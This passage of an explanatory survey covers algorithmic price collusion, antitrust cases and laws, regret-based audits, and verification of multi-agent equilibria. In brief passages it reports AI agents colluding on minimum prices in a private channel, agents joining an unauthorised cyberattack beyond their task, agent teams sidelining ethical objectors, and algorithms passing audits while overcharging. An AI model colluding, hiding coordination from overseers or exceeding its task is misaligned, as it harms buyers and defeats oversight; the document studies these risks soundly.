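Algorithms may lower prices in some of Amazon's markets, where sellers also bid for advertising. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) find evidence that prices can be lower when algorithms choose both the price and the bid. They attribute this to the algorithms learning to bid less against each other, which reduces the sellers' costs. The effect depends on shoppers finding it hard to compare products. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't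 Always Drive Prices Higher*, Berman says that advertising matters more for goods such as toothpaste, while people compare electronics much more.

### Landlords with the same software

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, had better data on software adoption. They hand-collected records of which US property managers had adopted rent-setting software and combined them with rents and occupancy for individual buildings from 2005 to 2019.

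The software made rents more responsive to the market, lowering them in downturns and raising them in recoveries, which alone could be an efficiency gain. But when Calder-Wang and Kim compared models of how landlords behave, the data favoured one in which users of the same software maximise their joint profit. They estimate that this coordination added $25 a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million homes, or about $1.3 billion a year.

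The estimate depends on the demand model used. The test also shows only which of the models compared fits better, and a good fit does not prove that landlords agreed to anything.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements between firms, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. Both require some kind of coordination between firms, which high prices alone don't prove.

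In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the American rule for plaintiffs without direct proof of an agreement. They must show that the firms behaved alike and that further circumstances, called plus factors, point to collusion. These include a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The first two often prove little in a market with few sellers, where each may keep its price high simply because it expects the others to match any cut.

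Courts require this extra evidence to avoid punishing independent decisions. An order against high prices that arise without an agreement would also be hard to design, because a court would have to tell each seller to ignore how its rivals are likely to react.

This rule leaves a gap for algorithms that learn independently. If two firms separately bought Q-learning programs, there might be no agreement to prove, even if the programs learned to punish price cuts. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that the gap is wider, because a single firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices without collusion, as the fast online seller does.

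Agents that talk to each other are a harder case. When Anthropic's pricing agents agreed on minimum prices in a private channel, their messages resembled those of human cartel members. A court would still have to decide whether an agent's promise counts as its firm's agreement if nobody at the firm wanted or knew about it. Lee notes that scholars are still asking who should be liable when no human intended to collude. In Lee's simulations, the seller that kept prices up was often not the one that profited most, so a penalty aimed at price leaders could miss the main beneficiary.

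### A shared supplier in the American courts

Most court cases so far concern rivals that use the same pricing company. If the company collects their confidential data and advises all of them, the arrangement is much closer to an ordinary conspiracy. Lawyers compare it to a wheel, with the pricing company as the hub and the rivals as the spokes. The plaintiffs must show a "rim", which is an agreement among the rivals themselves.

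In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, hotel guests sued several Atlantic City casino-hotels and Cendyn, the company behind the pricing software Rainmaker. They alleged that each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its private prices and occupancy figures, and that the software used all the hotels' data to recommend room rates. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations. They could override a recommendation, but Cendyn allegedly discouraged this and scored them on how often they did so.

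A district court dismissed the case because it saw no "rim", meaning no agreement among the competing hotels. The Third Circuit reversed on 29 July 2026, relying partly on the economics of casinos. Casinos earn more from gambling than from rooms, so they have an unusually strong reason to fill their rooms. Yet the guests alleged that between 2017 and 2019 occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. A hotel losing guests would normally cut its rates, unless it was confident that its rivals would keep theirs high.

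The court also gave weight to the allegation that the hotels knew their rivals were supplying the same kind of data. The hotels' power to reject recommendations did not defeat the claim, because firms can fix prices by agreement even if they don't always keep to it.

The judges allowed the case to continue but did not find that the hotels colluded. They had to assume the allegations were true, and they drew no conclusion about how Rainmaker works. They also accepted that using the same software as a rival isn't by itself a conspiracy.

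In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels and Cendyn, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review it. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the Third Circuit's new ruling could lead the Supreme Court to take up the question. But the two rulings may conflict less than they appear to. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as the first appeals court to rule directly on what plaintiffs must allege in a hub-and-spoke case about pricing algorithms.

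The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among courts to let claims of an agreement among the software's users go forward if the plaintiffs allege that the software pooled rivals' confidential data, and to dismiss them otherwise. On this test, two sellers would probably not be liable just because they use the same language model. Tian's prompt optimiser, which read both sellers' complete records and gave them the same advice, would be much more exposed to liability. Amazon's repricing tools would probably fall outside the test, because The Sling, a competition-policy website, finds no obvious sharing of sensitive data among them, although some are openly advertised as avoiding price wars.

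### Rent software and the state laws

The largest group of cases concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023. The US Justice Department also sued, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would bar the software from using competing landlords' confidential information when recommending a rent. The company could still train its models on such information once it was at least 12 months old.

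California and New York have passed laws about shared pricing algorithms. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. The law also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

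New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes but goes further. It covers software that collects data from at least two landlords or managers, processes the data with an algorithm and recommends rents or other terms. If a landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations, the law treats this as an unlawful agreement, so plaintiffs need not separately prove that the landlords agreed with one another.

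Neither California's law nor New York's covers independent learners. Two sellers whose separate programs track each other's public prices are not using a common algorithm as California defines it, and New York's law applies only to software that gathers data from several landlords.

### Collective dominance in Europe

European law offers a possible route that doesn't require an agreement. Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), published on 3 September, confirm that this collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination alone. They list four relevant factors:

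- The firms can arrive at a common understanding of how to coordinate.
- They can see whether the others are keeping to it.
- A credible deterrent gives each firm a reason not to depart from it.
- Competitors and customers can't upset the result.

The Commission expects that algorithms may lead to more findings of this kind. Algorithms from platforms or other third parties can help firms coordinate even when the firms differ, and AI can make rivals' behaviour easier to observe.

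Because of the third factor, the disputed question of whether threats keep prices high matters legally. The Commission would not have to prove that anyone made a threat or retaliated, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough of a deterrent. But if two programs charge high prices only because neither has discovered that undercutting would be profitable, the third factor would probably be absent. Buyers would still lose just as much, and an audit of each seller's data for regret might detect the problem.

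A finding of collective dominance would not by itself make the high prices illegal, because the law prohibits only the abuse of a dominant position. Plaintiffs don't have to prove that the firms intended to distort competition, which helps when software made the decisions. But the guidelines set out tests only for conduct that shuts out competitors. The Commission's approach to dominance also applies to overcharging customers, a different kind of abuse, but the guidelines include no test for when a price becomes excessive. The Commission acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination.

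## Can a rule on each agent separately prevent the harm?

Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement, so it can miss sellers whose agents independently learn to charge high prices. A rule for each agent would apply even without an agreement. A firm could comply whatever its rivals did, and a regulator could check one agent at a time.

The most obvious rule, that an agent must serve its principal faithfully, does not prevent the harm. Both agents in the job-queue game follow it when they flood the queue, and Sourbut and colleagues proved that perfectly aligned agents can lose nearly all the achievable welfare. A useful rule has to require something else, such as low regret, a different objective for the agent, or safe behavior when the agent runs alone.

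### Regret for each price

External regret compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by always playing the best single action. Swap regret, also called calibrated regret, compares the agent's earnings with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each of its actions with another.

Suppose two hotels compete each night for one guest. The guest will pay up to 10 and takes the cheaper room, or tosses a coin if the prices are equal. The hotels have no costs and charge whole-number prices. Half the nights are quiet and half are busy. The table shows the prices and what the first hotel's agent earns on average.

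| | Rival's price | Agent's price | Agent earns | If it always charged 5 | If it charged 9 instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Busy night | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Average | | | 5 | 5 | 7 |

No single price would have made the agent more than the 5 a night it earned, so it has no external regret. But charging 9 whenever it charged 10 would have made it 7 a night, so its swap regret is 2. On busy nights it matches a high price that it could profitably undercut. External regret doesn't capture this because a fixed price of 9 would also apply on quiet nights, when it would lose the guest.

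In general, let *u*ₜ(*p*) be the profit that price *p* would have earned in round *t* against the prices the rivals actually charged. After *T* rounds, swap regret is

max over σ of (1/*T*) · Σₜ [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)],

where *p*ₜ is the agent's price in round *t* and σ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each price. External regret considers only the rules that replace every price with the same one, so it is never larger than swap regret.

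If every seller's swap regret shrinks to zero, the record of their prices approaches a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, prices may move together, for instance because every hotel knows which nights are busy, but no seller could gain by consistently replacing one of its prices with another.

### Auditing a seller from its own records

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose treating a seller as non-collusive if its swap regret shrinks towards zero. They reason that each colluding seller could earn more by lowering its price, given what the others charge. Any seller can meet the standard, because some learning algorithms achieve it whatever the rivals do.

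An auditor who uses this standard doesn't have to determine whether threats or learning errors keep prices high. A seller that keeps its price high to avoid a price war and a seller that never learned that undercutting is profitable both show regret, because each would have earned more by charging less, given its rivals' actual prices.

The standard can conflict with a principal's interests. An agent that keeps its price high to avoid a price war fails the audit, even if the high price is best for its firm. Hartline and colleagues accept this conflict, and they consider pricing algorithms that account for rivals' reactions problematic. A limit on swap regret would give courts a measurable way to order sellers to ignore how rivals will react.

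The auditor uses records from the seller's software, which logs each price, the resulting sales, and the probability with which it chose that price. The auditor does not need the algorithm's code, which may contain trade secrets and reveals little if the algorithm is a neural network. Tests on simulated inputs can also mislead. Volkswagen, for example, made cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

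The auditor must then estimate how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. Suppose an algorithm charges 9 on a random 5% of nights. When it charges 9 and sells a room, the auditor counts 20 sales (1 divided by 5%). On all other nights the auditor counts none. Over many nights, the average count approaches the average number of rooms the seller would have sold per night if it had always charged 9. The auditor can then find the best replacement for each price and add up the gains.

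The original method works only if the algorithm has some chance of charging every price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes that requirement. If the algorithm never charges a certain price, the auditor counts the gap against the seller by assuming the highest sales that the records allow. Since raising a price can't increase sales, this figure is the estimated sales at the next lower price the algorithm does charge.

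The audit may need a lot of data. Suppose a seller chooses among ten prices of up to 1, each with a probability of at least 2%. Distinguishing a regret of 0.05 from one of 0.1 with 95% confidence could then take about 1.7 billion rounds, by the formula in the 2025 paper. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

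### Passing the audit while overcharging

A rule requiring only low external regret would be simpler, and many standard learning methods already satisfy it. The 2024 paper shows how this rule fails when a seller has private information, much as in the hotel example. One seller charges 0.30 to buyers it recognises as unwilling to pay much, and matches its rival's price of 0.66 for everyone else. Its external regret is low because no single price for all buyers would have earned it more, but it would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66.

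The 2025 paper proves that a limit on external regret is too weak a rule even if neither seller has private information. The proof concerns learners that favour whichever price has the best overall record, such as the weights method described earlier. Nisan and Zerah found that two such learners compete with each other. But in one market that Hartline and colleagues constructed, a rival can manipulate such a learner so that both sellers charge more than the competitive price for a fixed fraction of rounds. Both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, while their external regret shrinks to zero.

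A test of swap regret would catch at least one of them. But a seller can pass even this test if the auditor doesn't know its costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and no memory of past prices. After a million rounds, the learners usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 at the most profitable equilibrium.

In this market, if a rival charges 0.65, a seller that charges *p* (at most 0.65) sells to about 0.94 − *p* of the buyers, as a fraction. If its cost is *c*, its profit is (*p* − *c*)(0.94 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is halfway between *c* and 0.94. With its true cost of 0.1, the first seller should charge 0.52. But 0.60 would be the most profitable price if its cost were 0.26, so the record looks like honest pricing by a less efficient firm.

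The auditor uses whichever plausible cost gives the seller the lowest regret. The estimated regret was about 0.012 at the true cost and 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost, but pass if the auditor considered costs of up to 0.3 plausible. The seller had not lied, since its algorithm used the true cost. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each market. Companies that supply pricing software could also record the costs their clients enter.

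### High prices against a rival that never reacts

The audit also protects buyers much less if only one seller has to pass it. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied a market where one seller installs a no-regret learner and its rival then chooses how to price. They proved that prices stay above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price as long as the rival earns at least what it would earn by pricing randomly. This holds even if the learner has no swap regret and the rival ignores everything the learner does.

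A simple case shows how this works. Two sellers without costs offer the same product to one buyer, who pays up to 1 and chooses the cheaper seller. The rival draws its price at random from a fixed distribution. For any *p* from 1/*e* (about 0.37) up to just below 1, its price is higher than *p* with probability 1/(*ep*), and it charges exactly 1 the remaining 37% of the time. If the learner charges *p*, it therefore earns

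*p* · 1/(*ep*) = 1/*e* ≈ 0.37

on average, whichever *p* it chooses in that range. With a tiny adjustment to the distribution, the rival can make a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner settles there and makes the sale only when the rival charges 1. In the other 63% of rounds, the rival makes the sale at an average price of 0.58, so it also earns 0.37. The buyer pays 0.74 on average, although competition would have pushed the price almost to zero.

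The rival makes no threat, because its prices don't depend on the learner's behaviour. It isn't making a mistake either, because although it could earn almost 1 in a single round by slightly undercutting the learner, doing so regularly would lead the learner to undercut too. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that a suitable fixed distribution of prices and a learner without swap regret can form a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms. The harm is therefore an equilibrium harm in the strict sense, which contradicts the common view among economists that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimise.

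Hartline and colleagues reply that the rival would fail their audit. In the example, the rival's regret is about 0.63 a round, since a price just under the learner's would have earned almost 1 instead of 0.37. They are right if the regulator audits both sellers, because average prices in a two-seller market become competitive when neither seller has swap regret. But if only one firm complies, its rival can profit by not complying.

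In larger markets, a rule can lower prices even if not every seller follows it. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies *N* sellers of the same product whose strategies form an equilibrium. If one seller whose profit is at or below the median switches to a no-regret strategy, the average price falls to at most (ln *N* + 1)/*N* of the monopoly price, or 33% with ten sellers. This result assumes that the other sellers' agents keep the same strategies after the switch. If they can adapt, the price can stay high however many sellers there are.

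The guarantee is stronger with several no-regret sellers. With *M* of them, the price is at most *M*/*e*^(*M*−1) times the monopoly price, whatever the other sellers do. This limit is 74% with two, 41% with three and 9% with five. Low external regret may therefore be enough in a market where many sellers comply, even though it is too weak with two.

A regret limit helps buyers because it pushes sellers towards the single-round equilibrium, which is competitive. In the job-queue game, the single-round equilibrium is for both agents to flood the queue, and doing so leaves them with no regret of either kind. Low regret therefore does not remove the bad equilibrium in congestion and arms races, though it can limit the loss where a smoothness bound applies.

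### Rewarding an agent for its contribution to everyone

An agent in the job queue floods because it ignores the cost to the other firm. Its developer could change this by rewarding it for its marginal contribution, which is total welfare minus what total welfare would be if the agent were absent and the others did the same as before:

*D*ᵢ(*s*) = *W*(*s*) − *W*(*s* without agent *i*).

Researchers who train teams of agents call this a difference reward. Agent *i* cannot affect the second term, so when it changes its behaviour, its reward and total welfare change by the same amount.

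Suppose a firm alone on the cluster would get 2 if its agent held back and 3 if it flooded. The table shows the first agent's new reward.

| | Second agent holds back | Second agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent holds back** | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| **First agent floods** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

Holding back is now better by 1 whatever the second agent does. If both agents have this objective, both hold back and the dilemma disappears.

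The best outcome is always an equilibrium under this rule, because no agent can raise total welfare above its maximum. The price of stability is therefore 1. But a worse outcome can also be an equilibrium if improving on it requires several agents to change their actions at once.

Suppose the cluster also has a scheduler that gives each firm 2.5 if both agents use it, but an agent that uses it alone finishes no work. If both agents hold back, total welfare is 4. If only one switches to the scheduler, total welfare falls to 2 and that agent's reward falls from 2 to 0. Both agents therefore keep holding back, although using the scheduler together would raise total welfare to 5. The price of anarchy is 4/5 even though both agents care about everyone's welfare.

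The rule's effect also depends on whom *W* counts. In the pricing version of the game, holding back means keeping the price high. If *W* counts only the sellers, the new objective leads them to price like a cartel without any threat or agreement. If *W* also counts buyers, both sellers in the standard pricing market charge their cost of 1 at equilibrium and make no profit.

A firm therefore has little reason to adopt the rule by itself. In the job queue, an agent that holds back while the other floods earns its firm 0 instead of 1. To apply the rule, a firm must also estimate everyone's benefits with and without its agent, and it usually can't do that from its own records.

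### Agents that are safe alone

Developers often test an agent by itself before releasing it. Such a test can't reveal the harm in the job queue, because an agent that floods an otherwise empty cluster harms nobody. Similarly, a pricing agent without competitors has nobody to collude with.

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) call an agent safe in isolation if, running alone, it never tries to run a dangerous program, whatever its initial input. They prove, by constructing examples, that two agents can each be safe in isolation but unsafe together.

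For each number *k*, there is a sender agent and a receiver agent. The sender sends the message *k* to its partner and stops. The receiver runs a dangerous program if it receives the message *k*, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, because the sender never runs a program and the receiver never gets a message. A sender and a receiver together are unsafe exactly when their numbers match.

So we can't write a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, so both must be on it. Sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so they must be on it too. The list then approves sender 1 and receiver 1, which are unsafe together.

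A tester could catch these receivers by sending them every possible message. Franco and Gershenson's second construction escapes this test. Neither agent ever runs a dangerous program, but one agent's output becomes the other's input, and the combined calculation is dangerous. However, the construction relies on a narrow definition, under which a program is dangerous only if it produces exactly the same outputs as a known dangerous one. The second agent runs a lightly disguised version of that known program, which therefore doesn't count as dangerous.

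The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real agents cause harm together. Franco and Gershenson point to a recent hacking incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 90% of the agents active there joined a cyberattack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Franco and Gershenson compare this to an infection that spreads through contact. But nobody had shown that the agents were safe alone, so the incident may not be a case of safe agents becoming harmful together.

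### Do aligned agents make an aligned group?

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, giving the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents built on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants on business problems modelled on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

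When Claude Opus 4.1 agents acted as consultants, teams did better on the business goals than single agents but followed ethical principles less closely. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point scale based on Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Single agents refused tasks more often, and refusals earned high ethics scores, but the difference was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also rated the single agents' work as more ethical, at 0.72 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

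The transcripts suggest that dividing up the work was partly responsible. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Some agents did object, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped sending them emails.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, most of the difference disappeared in two of the three settings. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were than those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

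| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

Claude Sonnet 4 showed large differences, as Opus 4.1 did, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent difference. Training individual models better can therefore improve how they behave in teams, but not reliably. The agents in each team also shared one goal, so the study provides little evidence about agents with rival principals.

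Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites this study to support the claim that alignment does not compose, meaning that aligned agents don't necessarily form an aligned group. Großmann also cites simulations in which pressure to conform pushed a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each held by default. But Großmann concedes that none of the studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

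This weakens the experimental evidence considerably. A consultant that neglects ethics when given a narrow job may have a flaw that a single-agent test failed to reveal. The improvement with Opus 4.5 fits that explanation, but better training did not fix everything, since the result for news recommendations was unchanged.

The objection doesn't affect the mathematical results, which assume perfectly aligned agents. The job-queue game is enough to show that agents can each be aligned with their own principal without being aligned as a group. The dilemma in that game disappears if every agent is aligned with everyone's welfare, but the agents can still fail to coordinate on switching to the better scheduler.

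## Can one check in advance that every equilibrium is acceptable?

Agents that are safe alone can cause harm together, so a designer may want to check the whole system before anyone uses it. Rational verification automates this check for small systems. The designer supplies a model of the system, a goal for each agent and a requirement for the system. A program then works out whether the requirement holds in some, all or none of the equilibria.

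### All behaviours or only equilibrium behaviours

The standard way to check a design is model checking. A program represents the system as a graph, with a node for each possible state and an arrow for each possible step. A run is an endless path through this graph. The program checks whether every run meets the requirement. If a run fails, the program usually shows it to the designer.

Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Verification*, argue that this test overlooks the agents' goals, which matter when agents work for different principals. Some runs are possible in principle but would require an agent to act against its own goal. Other behaviour, such as waiting until the last moment to bid on eBay ("sniping"), makes sense only in light of the agents' goals. They therefore propose checking only the runs that a Nash equilibrium can produce.

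Designers usually write requirements and goals in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Two of its operators are enough here:

- "Always *p*" is true of a run if *p* holds at every step.
- "Infinitely often *p*" is true if, however far the run has gone, *p* will hold again at some later step.

A goal of succeeding "infinitely often" puts no limit on the gaps between successes, so an agent that succeeds only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on still meets it. In the simplest version of rational verification, an agent's payoff is 1 if the run satisfies its goal and 0 otherwise.

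### A shared channel

Suppose two agents share a communication channel. In each round, each agent either requests the channel or waits, and then sees what the other did. An agent gets through if it alone requests the channel, and if both request it, neither gets through. Each agent's goal is to get through infinitely often. The designer requires only that at least one agent gets through infinitely often.

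In one equilibrium the agents take turns. Both meet their goals, so neither can gain by changing strategy. In another, both request the channel in every round and neither gets through. An agent that changes strategy alone gains nothing, because the other still requests the channel every time. The requirement therefore holds in some equilibrium but not in every one.

The distinction between "some" and "every" also separates the price of stability, which depends on the best equilibrium, from the price of anarchy, which depends on the worst. If welfare is the number of agents that meet their goals, the best equilibrium achieves 2 out of a possible 2, so the price of stability is 1. The worst achieves 0, so the price of anarchy is 0. A designer could also require total cost to be at most twice the lowest possible. If every equilibrium meets this requirement, the price of anarchy is at most 2,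 and if at least one does, the price of stability is at most 2.

Almagor, Alur and Bansal (2018), in *Equilibria in Quantitative Concurrent Games*, study the price of anarchy and the price of stability in games where each step has a cost. In one example, two agents reach their target only if both choose to finish in the same round, and each round costs each agent 1. If one tries to finish alone, neither ever reaches the target. Finishing together in the first round is an equilibrium, but so is finishing together in the thousandth, because neither agent can finish earlier by itself. The price of stability is 1, while the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

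The channel has many more equilibria than the two above. Every possible run is an equilibrium run, even one in which both agents wait for ever. To sustain a run, each agent follows its part until the other agent departs from its own, and then requests the channel in every round. An agent that departs gets through at most once more, so it can't gain. The threat is also credible, because once both agents request the channel in every round, neither gains by stopping. Assuming that the agents are rational therefore doesn't rule out any run.

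That assumption helps more when an agent can secure its goal by itself. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of servers that keep copies of the same data. Each server can answer clients or switch to a mode for exchanging updates, and its goal is to be in update mode infinitely often. The rules allow all the servers to answer clients forever, so a model checker would report that updates might stop. But each server can switch to update mode whatever the others do, so in every equilibrium each one keeps returning to it.

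### How EVE finds equilibria

Gutierrez and colleagues built a tool called EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment) that automates the search. It relies on punishment, as in the channel. For each agent, EVE finds the states from which the other agents, acting together, could stop it from meeting its goal. Then, for each possible set of winners (the agents that meet their goals), it looks for a run in which the winners succeed and any loser that departs from the run ends up in a state where the others can punish it. Every equilibrium run has this form.

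EVE checks whether a requirement holds in every equilibrium by searching for an equilibrium that violates it. If it finds one, it produces the agents' strategies so the designer can see what went wrong.

A system can also pass this check because it has no equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium only when players can randomise, and EVE covers only strategies without random choices. A designer should therefore first use EVE to check that an equilibrium exists.

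*Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) studies the same problem for a designer who controls one agent and wants to know how the others will respond to it. If the others have no equilibrium response, the designer's agent passes the check automatically. Brice and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which the requirement must hold for every response that is as close to an equilibrium as possible.

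### How long the check takes

The table shows how long EVE took to analyse the servers on an ordinary desktop computer, with a limit of two hours.

| Servers | States | Possible steps | Does an equilibrium exist? | Does a property hold in some equilibrium? | Does a property hold in every equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.02 s | 0.24 s | 0.08 s |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.42 s | 3.5 s | 1.4 s |
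| 6 | 64 | 729 | 17 s | 634 s | 336 s |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203 s | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 s | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

Checking every equilibrium took 13 times as long with six servers as with five, so a computer ten times as fast would not make up for one extra server. EVE did better on a protocol in which agents vote on who may change a data item, checking every equilibrium in about 12 minutes with eight agents, 9 states and 1,280 possible steps.

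When the agents' goals are written in general temporal logic, checking that every equilibrium is acceptable is complete for doubly exponential time. This means that an algorithm can do it in time that grows roughly like 2^(2^*n*), where *n* is the length of the input, and that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. For *n* = 5, 2^*n* is 32 but 2^(2^*n*) is about 4.3 billion. Most of this time is due to the agents' goals, since ordinary model checking takes time that grows only like 2^*n* with the length of the requirement.

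Simpler goals make the problem much easier. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1), short for General Reactivity of rank 1. Its statements have the form "if each of these conditions holds infinitely often, then each of those does too". An agent's goal might be that if the channel works infinitely often, its requests get through infinitely often. With GR(1) goals, the problem is complete for polynomial space, as is ordinary model checking with this kind of temporal logic. If the requirement is also in GR(1) and the number of agents is fixed, a program can check in polynomial time whether some equilibrium meets it.

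Most of the agents in earlier examples have numerical goals, such as profit. If each agent cares about its long-run average payoff, the problem is again complete for polynomial space. But the Q-learners in the pricing experiments discount future profits, and Brice and colleagues show that discounting makes the problem at least as hard as another that no known algorithm can solve. Brice describes that other problem as still open in the doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–2025).

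Some versions of this question are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case. One such version has more than two agents who can't see everything that has happened. Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the question is also undecidable in general when chance affects the system and each agent maximises the probability of meeting its goal.

### Building an agent for rational partners

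A designer who controls one agent can use the same ideas to construct it. Traditional methods of constructing a program from a specification assume that everything around the program is hostile. Under that assumption, no program for agent 1 can succeed in the channel example, because agent 2 might request the channel in every round just to block agent 1.

*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) assumes instead that the other agents pursue their own goals. Its method takes those goals and the designer's requirement, and produces a program together with a suggested strategy for each of the other agents. The resulting run must meet the requirement, and no other agent may gain by departing from its suggested strategy.

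In their example, two agents share files. Each wants to download infinitely often but can download only when the other uploads, and neither cares about uploading. The designer's agent uploads in the first round, then copies the other agent's previous action in each later round, so the other agent can keep downloading only if it keeps uploading.

A similar program works for the channel. Agent 1 requests the channel until it gets through, waits one round, and then repeats. Agent 2 can get through only while agent 1 is waiting, and agent 1 waits only after getting through itself. So if agent 2 meets its goal, agent 1 does too. Agent 2 can meet its goal by taking turns, so every best response for agent 2 meets both agents' goals. Controlling one agent is therefore enough to remove the bad equilibrium.

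The program fails if both firms install it. Both agents then make a request in every round, waiting for a success that never comes. This looks exactly like the bad equilibrium, but it is a fault in the agents, because either could get through regularly by waiting every other round.

Fisman and colleagues' definition is optimistic, because it requires only one good equilibrium and assumes that the other agents will follow the strategies suggested to them. This is reasonable for a published technical standard, which programmers expect one another to follow. A firm whose agent deals with unfamiliar agents needs the pessimistic version, in which every equilibrium among the other agents must meet the requirement. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) studies both versions. The pessimistic version can be far harder to solve. For a very general class of preferences, *An Automata-Based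 Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) proves that the optimistic version is PSPACE-complete, while the pessimistic version is undecidable even with two players.

### Learned agents and language models

All these methods need an exact model of the system. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to do without one by letting agents learn through trial and error. They used eight small games with two or three agents, whose goals were written in a version of temporal logic for finite runs.

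After training, they tested how often each agent met its goal. If an agent succeeds in a share *p̂* of *n* test runs, its true probability of success lies within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*))

of *p̂* with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. This guarantee holds however the agents learned.

The evidence that the agents had reached an equilibrium is weaker. Adalat and colleagues trained each agent further while keeping the others fixed, and measured how much its success rate improved. For the best learners, the agents' gains totaled less than 5 percentage points in seven of the eight games, but about 21 in the eighth, a game about harvesting shared apples. Small gains don't prove that the agents are at an equilibrium, because longer training might find a better strategy. The one method with a proof of convergence finished only in the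 simplest game and ran out of time after 96 hours in the others.

The learning method also finds only one combination of strategies, so it can't show that every equilibrium is acceptable. Adalat and colleagues did show that one game had no acceptable equilibrium. They required a guard to catch an intruder at least 30% of the time, but a separate calculation showed that the guard could catch an intruder using the best evasion only about 13% of the time. Even if agents were allowed to fall 5 percentage points short of their best response, no equilibrium could exceed 18%, so more training would not have helped.

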